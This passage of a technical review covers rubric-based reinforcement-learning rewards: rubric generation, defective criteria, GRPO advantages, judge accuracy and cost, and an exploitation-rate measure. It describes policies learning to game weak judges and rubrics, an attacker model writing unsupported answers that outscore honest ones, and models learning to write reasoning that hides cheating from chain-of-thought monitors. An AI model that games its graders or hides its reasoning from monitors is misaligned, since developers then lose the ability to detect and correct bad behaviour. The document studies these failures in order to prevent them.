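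That is a reason to word and test such items carefully, but not to drop all of them. The aspirin item in the parent's rubric concerns the one piece of advice that could do serious harm. Phrasing it as "the reply does not recommend aspirin" and giving it a positive weight avoids the confusion over signs, but a reply that never discusses medicines then earns the points too. The balance between items that reward content and items that reward restraint also affects how much policies pad their answers, which a later section covers.

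### How RubricHub generates rubrics

RubricHub is a public collection of about 110,000 prompts, each with its own rubric. Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, built it using only language models, and several later experiments train on it. The prompts come from existing collections. Medicine and science each supply 27.1%, instruction-following 20.9% and writing 15.9%, and the rest is general conversation. The rubrics come from a three-stage process, which the question about the feverish child can illustrate.

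1. A model receives the parent's question, a reference reply and a list of principles for good rubrics. The principles say, among other things, that each criterion should test one thing, avoid vague terms and not overlap with the others, and that at least three graders should be able to reach consistent scores. The model writes a draft rubric. Li and colleagues include the reference reply because rubrics written from the question alone tend to drift into generic or invented criteria.
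2. Other strong models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write drafts of their own. One may ask for signs of dehydration and another for advice on when a fever needs treatment at all. A model then merges the drafts into one base rubric, removing duplicates and settling contradictions. This stage is meant to correct for the blind spots of any single writer.
3. The pipeline picks two replies that score highly on the rubrics so far, and a model looks for whatever makes them better than merely good. If one of them tells the parent how many hours without a wet nappy should cause concern, that could become a new criterion. The final rubric is the base rubric plus these harder items.

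The third stage is meant to keep scores from bunching at the top as the policy improves. On the finished rubrics, even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages only about 0.6, which leaves a small policy plenty of room to improve.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of each pipeline stage by training Qwen3-14B with medical rubrics from successive versions of the pipeline. They tested the trained models on two medical benchmarks, HealthBench and LLMEval-Med.

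| Rubrics used for training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, plain request | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With a reference reply and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With drafts from several models merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder items added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

More than half of the gain on HealthBench comes from the first refinement, which also requires the fewest resources. This agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding about reference answers. The large final jump on LLMEval-Med is less certain, because what appears to be the same policy scores 75.3 rather than 79.5 in the comparison with and without pitfalls. If the lower score is right, the harder items added nothing.

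Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions. A policy trained on the new rubrics scored 62.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.7 for the original rubrics. The pipeline probably explains only part of the gain. A policy trained on rubrics from a plain request to GPT-5.1 scored 60.9, though on different prompts, and GPT-5.1 writes much better than the models Gunjal and colleagues used in 2025.

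The principles limit a rubric to 25 criteria, but the finished rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30 because the last stage only adds items. The replies that define "exceptional" are ones the base rubric favoured, so if that rubric rewards thoroughness for its own sake, the harder items are likely to reward it even more.

The project's best policy, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 69.3 on HealthBench, which grades answers with rubrics, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 67.2. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the policy scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. Because the small model beat GPT-5 only on the rubric-graded test, it has probably become good at meeting rubrics to some extent, as well as at medicine.

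### What a policy learns from a flawed rubric

One of Gunjal and colleagues' published examples shows how a rubric can go wrong even when its writer follows sensible instructions. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, "considering the principles of 'likes dissolve likes' and the role of Ksp values". It also asks for examples of how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. Ksp, the solubility product, describes how far a salt breaks up into ions in a saturated solution, so it isn't much use for boric acid, which dissolves as whole molecules. "Immulcifiers" is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", substances that keep droplets of one liquid suspended in another.

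The reference answer is a single sentence, which states that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. From it, o3-mini produced seven items:

- two essential items, for stating the right direction and for explaining it by the polarity of the solvents;
- three important items, for discussing the typical relevance of Ksp, explaining how immulcifiers modify solubility (with an example), and analysing the chemical properties of the substances;
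- an optional item for extra examples or detail;
- a pitfall for assuming that Ksp values directly determine the solubility of boric acid.

Only the item on direction could have come from the reference answer. The writer took the rest from the wording of the question or from its own knowledge, and copied the garbled word too. The scores below are for four invented replies, using the training weights and assuming a judge that follows the list literally.

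| Reply | What it misses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer, word for word | Everything except the direction and the pitfall | 0.36 |
| A full explanation that reads "immulcifiers" as emulsifiers and says they don't bear on the comparison | The item on immulcifiers | 0.87 |
| The same explanation, plus a confident account of how immulcifiers raise solubility | Nothing | 1.00 |
| A full discussion that gets the direction the wrong way round | The item on direction | 0.81 |

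The reference answer comes last, behind a reply that gets the question wrong. Its low rank is partly reasonable, because the question asked for an explanation and a bare sentence doesn't give one. The difference between the second and third replies is harder to defend. If several of the sixteen sampled replies include a made-up role for immulcifiers, the more careful reply can score below the group average, and GRPO then makes replies like it less common.

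Over many such prompts, a policy would learn to write longer answers, to find something to say about every phrase in a question, even phrases that make no sense, and to avoid telling the user that part of the question is confused. A lenient judge might accept the correction about emulsifiers and remove the penalty, but the reward would then be right only because the judge ignored the rubric. A pass/fail check on the direction would not have measured the quality of the explanation, but it would have ranked the wrong reply last.

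### Types of defective criterion

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts such defects into nine types. Experts at Snorkel AI, a data company, criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The team grouped the criticisms, with help from a language model, until they found no new types of defect in additional rubrics. Most of the examples below come from the paper's definitions.

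| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | 10 points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Nothing to check against | 10 points for correct totals on 30 invoices, with no totals supplied |
| Several requirements in one item | One item for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criterion | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line, and no item covers the length or the subject line |
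| Too rigid | Code must use one particular library when others would do |
| Redundant | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" |
| Hackable | Points for at least ten pros and ten cons, whether or not they are relevant |
| Misaligned | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
| Badly weighted | A decision memo earns 5 points for its filename and 1 for its recommendation |

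Redundant, misaligned and hackable items cause the most trouble when the rubric becomes a reward. Redundant items reward the policy several times for the same behaviour, which amounts to a hidden change in the rubric's weights. In the example, every point goes to clarity. A misaligned item rewards something that nobody asked for, and the policy will learn to do it. The immulcifier item is misaligned because it builds a mistake in the question into the standard for a good answer. A hackable item is tied to a surface feature that is easy to inflate, such as length, keywords or the number of headings, so the policy can earn the points without doing what the item was supposed to measure.

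To test whether these defects have measurable effects, Aich and colleagues deliberately introduced them into 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks, producing 720 defective versions. Of their several measures, the most informative was the share of items that five expert personas, played by GPT-5.5, judged essential to the task. Hackable items lowered this share the most, followed by rigid and misaligned ones. A developer can therefore screen for these defects by asking a panel of model personas whether the task needs each item.

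A simple classifier using all the measurements identified the type of defect in 75.0% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, identified it in 56.7% of cases by reading the rubrics, and recognised an undamaged rubric as sound only 18% of the time. Aich and colleagues conclude that developers learn more from measuring a rubric than from inspecting it. However, the comparison favours the classifier, which used the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original. Opus saw only one version, as would someone checking a new rubric.

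The team also found that in 10 of the 48 expert-written rubrics it could score on this point, the heavier items tended to be the ones the panel considered less essential. The panel is again the five GPT-5.5 personas, so the experts are disagreeing with a model about what matters, and the experts may be right. Long rubrics also dilute their essential items even when experts choose the weights. In the 60 expert rubrics, an answer that failed only the lightest core item would keep, on average, 95% of its score, a figure that depends less on the panel's judgement.

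Aich and colleagues also found that merging two rubric items into one raised the items' average relevance, because a compound item touches on more of the task, but made the rubric harder to apply consistently. A developer who selects automatically generated rubrics by average relevance will therefore end up with compound items. Aich and colleagues didn't train any policies on the damaged rubrics, so they can't say how much each defect harms a model. They name measuring this as the next experiment.

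### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

In *ImpossibleRubrics* (September 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues looked for rubrics that score a false claim higher than an honest admission that the evidence is lacking. They built 169 tasks, each with a small packet of documents and a question that calls for a firm conclusion the documents can't support. The honest answer is to explain why no such conclusion follows. For each task, they also wrote a certificate listing which claims the evidence permits and which it doesn't.

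In the test, a model sees the question and the documents, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric worth 100 points. Claude Opus 5, as the attacker, reads the rubric and writes whatever answer will score highest, honest or not. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, scores that answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric. A checker then compares the attacker's answer with the certificate. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer breaks the certificate and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

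In one task, the model must give a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no prevention trials, and only very uncertain evidence for patients already in hospital. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave 30 points for stating one percentage without hedging, with a note to graders that a refusal should get none of them. It gave another 20 for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that if there are no trials, the probability is zero. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents provide no such probability, scored 36.

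As in the boric acid case, the writer turned a fault in the question into a criterion. The user demanded a number, so the rubric rewarded giving one.

Qin and colleagues ran 150 of the tasks with rubrics written by eleven models. The rubrics' failure rate ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. Failures were concentrated in tasks where evidence was insufficient or sources conflicted. Among the three Claude models whose failures were broken down by question type, none wrote a rubric that failed on questions with a false premise.

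The team then picked 45 hard tasks on which earlier rubrics had mostly failed. Failure rates on these tasks ranged from 36% to 98%. A crude generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging failed on 64% of them, and rubrics from seven of the eleven models failed at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can help an attacker, because an item such as "state the threshold" reveals which unsupported claim to make. This qualifies the case for prompt-specific rubrics, though the rubrics by Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models were specific and failed less often than the generic one.

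Rubrics that Qin and colleagues derived from the certificates didn't fail on any of the 45 hard tasks. Someone who knows the limits of the evidence can therefore grade these tasks honestly. But the checker used the same certificates to decide what counted as a violation, so the rubrics could have passed even if the certificates were wrong.

When the writing model was told to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, the failure rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the fall for Sonnet 5 was larger than chance would easily explain, and even that is doubtful after allowing for the three comparisons. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a more elaborate method, automatically revising generated rubrics against adversarial answers.

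These rates also depend heavily on the checker, so a figure such as "8% of rubrics fail" is meaningful only if the checker is named. Qin and colleagues had three models check the same answers against the certificates for 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, with the attacks and scores already fixed. The attack succeeded in 33% of cases according to Opus 5, 67% according to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% according to GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models also found all 15 of the violations that Opus 5 found, which suggests that Opus 5 was the most lenient. But all three read the same certificates, and there is no independent verdict to show which is most accurate.

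The attacker is a harsher test than training, at least at the start, because a policy in training doesn't read its rubric and try to beat it. Qin and colleagues ran a milder test on 18 of the hard tasks. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each question without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the one with the highest rubric score. In five tasks none of the answers was honest. In the other 13, the judge always picked an honest answer. Overall, 27.8% of the picks were dishonest, compared with 44.4% for picking at random.

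So the kind of rubric that a determined attacker can exploit may still steer ordinary answers towards honesty. But choosing the best of five answers puts very little optimization pressure on the rubric. Qin and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which repeats the choice over thousands of updates, each starting from a policy already pushed towards higher scores.

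## Grading an answer and computing the reward

Once a prompt has a rubric, the trainer scores each sampled answer against it and uses the scores to update the policy. This requires choosing which model grades the answers, how many criteria it grades at once, and how to combine its verdicts on the criteria into a score. These choices affect which answers the policy learns to write.

### The weighted sum

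The most direct method is the formula given earlier, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. They divide by the total weight so that rewards are comparable between prompts with different rubrics.

One example is their question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours. A short answer might read, in full: "The full deficit is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but correcting it all at once is risky, so give about 150 mEq over the first four hours." This dose, in milliequivalents (mEq), matches the reference. A much longer answer lists the patient's blood values, interprets them, works through the same formula and warns against correcting the acidity too fast. It then recommends half the total, 390 mEq, which is 2.6 times the reference dose. The table shows the scores for both answers under the training weights.

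| Item | Weight | Short answer, 150 mEq | Long answer, 390 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | met | missed |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit | 0.7 | met | met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | missed | met |
| Comments on what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | missed | met |
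| Avoids the pitfall of not mentioning the risk | 0.9 | met | met |
| Total | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Both answers score 4.3/5.3, or about 0.81. The answers are hypothetical, and although the example they are scored on is published, Gunjal and colleagues do not report these scores. The calculation also assumes that the judge gives credit on the pitfall item for mentioning the risk, as the training weights require.

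The two answers also tie under the rubric's original weights, which run from 1 to 5. Both score 18/23, or 0.78, so reducing the weights to four labels didn't cause the tie. Because the score is a sum, an answer can make up for a missing essential item by satisfying an important one and an optional one.

Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote the rubrics to label an item "essential" if it was a critical fact or safety check whose absence makes an answer invalid. Under the weighted sum, however, an answer that fails the essential dose item can still score 0.81. If weights alone had to keep the other six items from outweighing the dose, its weight would have to rise from 1.0 to more than 4.3, their combined weight. Over half the reward would then depend on one number, and the rubric would be close to a pass/fail check.

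### What GRPO does with the scores

In the usual form of GRPO, the comparison with the group described earlier gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The further the advantage is from zero, the more strongly the update changes how likely the answer is.

Suppose the group contains the two answers above and two more, though real groups usually have eight or sixteen. One of the new answers meets every item. The other applies the formula to the patient's values and tells the doctor to give all 780 mEq, with no warning, which earns 1.7 of the 5.3 points. The mean reward for the four answers is 0.736 and the standard deviation is 0.252.

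| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 150 mEq | 1.000 | +1.05 | more likely |
| Short, 150 mEq | 0.811 | +0.30 | more likely |
| Long, 390 mEq | 0.811 | +0.30 | more likely |
| All 780 mEq, no warning | 0.321 | −1.65 | less likely |

GRPO reinforces the 390 mEq answer exactly as much as the short correct one because the 780 mEq answer lowers the average reward. If the policy improves and a second complete answer replaces the 780 mEq one, the advantages become +1 for the two complete answers and −1 for the other two. Training then discourages the short correct answer as strongly as the 390 mEq answer, which gives the wrong dose.

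Dividing by the standard deviation also lets a small gap in reward count as much as a large one. Suppose three of the four answers are complete and the fourth leaves out only the optional comment on the base deficit. The fourth answer's reward is 0.943, but its advantage is −1.73, so GRPO pushes against it slightly harder than it pushed against giving all 780 mEq in the table above. Whenever one answer in a group of four scores below three equal ones, its advantage is −1.73, however small the gap. In a group of sixteen, the advantage of one answer scoring below fifteen equal ones is −3.87. Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but skip the division, which keeps small gaps small. With the division, one mistaken verdict in an otherwise uniform group produces as large an update as a real difference in quality, so the judge's accuracy matters.

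### Negative weights

Gunjal and colleagues turned every penalty into a positively weighted item about avoiding the fault. A rubric can instead keep the fault as an item with a negative weight. The aspirin item for the feverish child would then be "recommends aspirin", with a weight of −5. There are at least two ways to score such an item.

Mahmoud and colleagues give credit for each fault the answer avoids:

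reward = (positive weights met + size of the negative weights avoided) / (size of all weights)

*Autorubric* subtracts a penalty for each fault the answer commits:

reward = (positive weights met − size of the negative weights triggered) / (positive weights)

It then raises any negative result to 0. If a rubric has only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls as the judge finds faults.

With weights of 5 for dehydration, 3 for fluids, 2 for dosage and −5 for aspirin, the two formulas give quite different numbers.

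| Reply to the parent | Credit for avoiding | Penalty for committing |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Meets all three positive items | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets all three, recommends aspirin | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Advises on fluids only, recommends aspirin | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Recommends aspirin and nothing else | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An empty reply earns a third of the marks under Mahmoud and colleagues' formula because it does no harm. This makes little difference to training with GRPO. Apart from the floor at zero, the two formulas are rescaled versions of each other, and GRPO removes the scaling when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The two rewards therefore produce the same advantages until a score reaches the floor. At the floor, a reply with useful advice on fluids scores no better than one with none, so the policy gets no signal for the partial improvement. The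 difference matters more to a person reading the raw scores, since a score of 0.33 could come from a partly useful reply or an empty one.

Negative weights work only if "met" means the same thing in the judge's instructions and in the reward formula. Mahmoud and colleagues' grading prompt tells the judge to answer "true" when a fault is present, even though this lowers the answer's score. Under that instruction, the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric (does not mention the risks) works correctly with its original weight of −1. Every weight in the team's training data was positive, so their runs don't test how well a judge follows the instruction.

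### One rating for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues' alternative, implicit aggregation, has the judge combine the criteria into one score. The judge receives the question, the answer and the full rubric with its labels, and returns an integer from 1 to 10 for how well the answer satisfies the rubric as a whole. The trainer rescales this rating to between 0 and 1.

A judge reading this way can notice that the long answer's explanation is of little use if the patient gets 390 mEq. Suppose it rated the complete answer 10, the short correct one 8, the 390 mEq one 4 and the 780 mEq one 2. The advantages would be +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, so GRPO would reinforce both answers with the right dose and discourage both with the wrong dose. These ratings are hypothetical, and a careless judge could give the long answer a 9.

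Implicit aggregation scored best in the experiments described earlier. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle", because the weights are hard to tune. They don't give an example, but the tie between the 150 and 390 mEq answers is the kind of failure one would expect. A weight that is sensible for one question can be far too low for another, and tuning 20,000 rubrics by hand is impractical. Gunjal and colleagues still think the choice depends on the application, since a weighted sum is easier to interpret, and they suggest that future work could learn the weights or change them during training.

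It isn't clear that the sum itself was the problem. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, makes many mistakes on individual criteria, as the next part shows, and some of the pitfalls had the wrong sign. A weighted sum passes those errors into the reward, whereas a judge giving one rating may be less affected by them. A better judge and cleaner rubrics might close the gap, but Gunjal and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

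Implicit aggregation also has drawbacks. The trainer gets a number with no record of which criteria the answer met, so a score that looks wrong can't be traced to a particular verdict. Overall ratings also tend to cluster at the top of the scale. *Autorubric* tests judges on CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations and reference quality labels, all written by a language model. Gemini 3 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, rated 64 of the 100 replies "very helpful", while the reference labels gave that rating to 20. It ranked the replies much better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between its total scores and the reference scores. That is encouraging for GRPO, which depends more on differences between scores than on their absolute levels. However, the 100 replies answer different questions and range from terrible to excellent, so they are much easier to tell apart than sixteen samples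 from one policy for the same prompt.

### Choosing the judge

A judge can wrongly mark a criterion as met, which is false credit, or as unmet, which is false refusal. Suppose a criterion requires a dose of about 150 mEq. A judge gives false credit if it accepts an answer that recommends "a cautious partial dose" with no figure. A judge looking for the number 150 may falsely refuse an answer that recommends three 50 mEq ampoules over four hours, even though the dose is right.

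False credit removes the policy's incentive to include the missing content, since an answer without a dose scores as well as one with it. False refusal pushes the policy towards the rubric's own wording. Either mistake can change how the answers in a group rank. For example, if the judge accepted 390 mEq as "about 150" in the group of four above, the long wrong answer would score 1.0 and have an advantage of +0.78, compared with +0.10 for the short correct one.

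Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often candidate judges make each mistake. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts from the RubricHub collection, then compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). These figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False credit, medical | False credit, science | False refusal, medical | False refusal, science |
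|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

GPT-4o-mini, the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, is wrong by this standard on about one in six medical criteria and one in four science criteria. On a 26-item rubric, roughly the average length in the collections Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, it would make four or five errors per medical answer, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, would make about two.

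Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's mistakes are false credit, which accounts for 37.1% of its medical verdicts, compared with 1.0% for false refusal. Giving credit this freely also wastes much of the rubric, because items the judge credits in every answer of a group don't affect the update. The ranking then depends on the few items it happens to refuse.

GPT-OSS-20B is also a useful option for a developer with a limited budget. In the table, it does nearly as well as the much larger GPT-OSS model and far better than the Qwen model, which has more parameters. Checking a few hundred of a judge's verdicts against a stronger model's is a better way to choose a judge than going by its size.

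These figures may not hold during rubric training. All the answers came from a policy before that training, and a policy that trains against the weaker judge learns to produce more of the answers the judge grades incorrectly, as the next section describes. The panel is also not ground truth. Its members agree with one another on 95–97% of criteria, but they are language models and could easily share the same misreadings.

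Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this using verdicts from medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They report macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on "met" and "not met" criteria so that a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B just over 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, therefore beats the weaker GPT-4o-mini by only 4 to 6 points, and it does as well as the panel meant to check it. This test used different rubrics and answers from older GPT-4 models, so it is better evidence of general grading ability than of accuracy on the training data.

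Stronger judges can also lean towards false credit. In CHARM-100, Gemini 3 Flash called 11 of the 28 factually wrong replies accurate, but only 2 of the 72 accurate replies wrong. A judge can see that a reply makes a claim about the right subject without knowing whether the claim is true.

Developers often try to improve a mediocre judge's grading by querying it several times, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with their 25 scores per item. *Autorubric* finds little evidence that this helps when the judge gives verdicts or graded labels. On 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the reference labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 19.4%. Repeating the same judge three or five times and combining the results improved Gemini by at most 1.1 points and made GPT-5.4-nano 2.0 to 4.1 points worse. A panel of all three models matched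 57.1%, less than Gemini alone. Each set-up ran only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between models is far larger than any gain from repetition.

Showing the judge examples of correct verdicts helped a little more on RiceChem, a set of human-graded university chemistry exam answers. Five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on 819 verdicts from 78.0% to 80.7%. A much smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned on this kind of grading reached 86.8%. But RiceChem has only 27 criteria, and every answer to a question is graded on the same ones. When each prompt has its own rubric, almost every criterion is new to the judge, so it usually has no graded answers for that criterion to learn from.

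### One call or many

A judge can grade each rubric criterion in a separate call or grade them all in one. *Autorubric* uses separate calls by default, arguing that a judge grading all the criteria together may let its impression of one quality affect its verdict on another, for example by grading a fluent reply more leniently on factual accuracy.

Mahmoud and colleagues grade all the criteria in one call. The judge returns a numbered list with a short explanation and a yes or no for each criterion. In their medical comparison with human experts, they also graded each criterion in a separate call, and agreement changed by less than 1.5 points. This is only one test and applies most directly to the kind of judge they used, but it suggests that a developer with a decent judge and clearly worded criteria loses little by using a single call. The case for separate calls is stronger when several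 criteria concern the same passage or when the rubric includes vague qualities such as clarity.

The wording of the grading prompt also matters because it determines how the judge handles cases that a rubric's author may not have considered. Mahmoud and colleagues tell the judge that an answer must satisfy every part of a criterion, except that one example is enough when a list begins with "such as", "for example" or "including". Under this rule, a reply to the parent that mentions only a dry mouth meets an item about "signs of dehydration, including few wet nappies, a dry mouth and no tears". A rubric author who wants all three signs must list them as requirements, preferably as separate items.

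Another choice is whether the judge may decline to answer. *Autorubric* allows a "cannot assess" verdict and by default drops the item from the sum. This is reasonable for evaluating a finished model but risky in a reward, because a policy could learn to be vague wherever it is likely to be wrong. If the judge declined to assess the short bicarbonate answer's use of the patient's blood values, the score would rise from 0.81 to 4.3/4.6, or 0.93. Judges also decline at the wrong times. For the one CHARM-100 criterion with a "not applicable" option, Gemini 3 Flash chose that option 16 times, and the reference labels agreed in only 6 of those cases. For training, it is safer to count an item the judge can't assess as unmet.

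### What judging costs

*Autorubric* reports one of the few published figures for the cost of grading. In the small run described earlier, which trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, Gemini 3 Flash graded every criterion in a separate call and cost about $12 for 50 training steps. Each step used 32 prompts with eight answers each, for a total of 12,800 answers. At 7.44 criteria per prompt, that is about 95,000 verdicts, or roughly 8,000 per dollar.

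The $12 paid for a modest result. When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh answers from the policy before and after training, the gain reported earlier fell from 0.039 to 0.023, which could easily be chance.

Grading large runs is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts for five epochs with 16 answers per prompt, or about a million answers. With 26 criteria per answer, that is about 26 million verdicts. At *Autorubric*'s price per verdict, with one call for each, grading the run would cost a little over $3,000. This is a rough extrapolation, since prices depend on the judge and the length of the answers. Grading the whole rubric in one call would cost considerably less, because the judge would read each answer once instead of 26 times.

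Mahmoud and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which they see as part of the reason developers still train with weak judges. There is evidence that cheap judges can be adequate for ranking systems. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded three research assistants on 65 questions with 931 criteria. Gemini was five to six times cheaper and ranked the three systems in the same order. However, the two judges agreed on only 78.5% of individual verdicts. Averaging over hundreds of criteria hides those disagreements in a ranking, whereas a reward depends on the few verdicts for one answer, so a judge that ranks systems well may be too noisy for training.

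### Whether the judge should see the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer, and the trainer has to decide whether to show it to the judge. With it, the judge might notice that the policy had guessed the dose, just as judges in the mathematics experiments described earlier caught faulty solutions by reading the steps.

Showing the judge the chain of thought may lead to false credit, because the user normally acts on the answer alone. For example, the judge may give credit for signs of dehydration that appear in the chain of thought but not in the reply to the parent. When the steps matter to the user, a rubric can require them in the answer, as the bicarbonate rubric does for the calculation.

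The other objection concerns safety. Developers read chains of thought to find out whether a model is cheating on a task or planning something it shouldn't. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, the policy may learn to write reasoning that the judge scores highly while behaving no better, and developers could then miss the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the safety documentation that the company wants developers to have before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also wants graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in their training environments, so the graders would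 have to detect exploits from the model's actions and submissions.

OpenAI accidentally broke this rule when graders scored chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that the mistake didn't make the models harder to monitor. This is reassuring about limited exposure in those runs, but it is weak support for grading reasoning on purpose, because a rubric aimed at the chain of thought would put much more direct pressure on it. For most rubrics, there is little downside to having the trainer strip out the chain of thought before calling the judge and having a separate monitor read the reasoning, without feeding its findings into the reward.

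## Telling real gains from gaming during training

The rubric score rises in almost any training run that works, whether the policy is learning to give better answers or learning what the judge accepts. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore treats the training score as "by itself uninformative" about which has happened.

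Suppose the average score for replies to the parent of the feverish child rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The replies may be better, but the policy may also have overfitted to its training prompts, found phrasings that the judge credits by mistake, or learned to meet every rubric item while the rest of the reply got worse. Testing on held-out prompts will expose overfitting but not the judge's mistakes, because the same judge will make them on new prompts too. Finding those mistakes requires a stronger judge to grade the same answers against the same rubrics, so that only the judge differs. To notice faults that the rubric leaves out, the stronger judge has to compare answers without seeing the rubric.

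Comparing reward on held-out and training prompts is the easiest check, but it establishes little by itself. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), held-out reward kept pace with training reward, which is good evidence against overfitting. But the training judge graded both sets, so a policy that had learned to fool that judge would have produced much the same curves. The paper acknowledges that it has no measurements of how well the judge agrees with people or other judges.

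### Four training runs with two judges

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published an experiment designed to separate real improvement from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of prompt set (12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts) and training judge (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B). GPT-4o-mini, which was less accurate in the judge comparison reported earlier, was the weak judge, and GPT-OSS-120B was the strong one. All other training settings were the same.

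Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 held-out prompts in its field. The training judge and the three reference judges from that comparison (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers. A criterion counted towards the reference score only if all three reference judges agreed that the answer met it.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the training and reference scores rose closely together. With GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose steeply, while the reference score rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357, then fell to 0.353 at the same steps.

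Training against a weak judge produced gains as measured by much stronger judges, but nearly all of them came in the first half of the run. After that, the training score kept rising while the stronger judges' scores barely improved.

### The exploitation rate

A gap between the two scores combines mistakes the judge made from the start with mistakes the policy has since learned to provoke. Mahmoud and colleagues isolate the new ones by looking only at criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the checkpoint before. They call a new credit incorrect if all three reference judges reject it. Then

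exploitation rate = (weight of incorrect new credits) / (weight of all new credits)

Consider an invented example with one prompt, a parent's question about a child's fever. The rubric now has a fifth item, which checks whether the answer covers how long the fever can last before the child should see a doctor.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 200 | Training judge, step 225 | Reference judges, step 225 | Result |
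|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of dehydration | 5 | not met | met | all reject | new, incorrect |
| Small amounts of fluid often | 3 | met | met | all reject | not new |
| Dose depends on weight | 2 | not met | met | all accept | new, correct |
| No aspirin | 5 | met | met | all accept | not new |
| How long a fever can last | 3 | not met | met | two reject, one accepts | new, not counted as incorrect |

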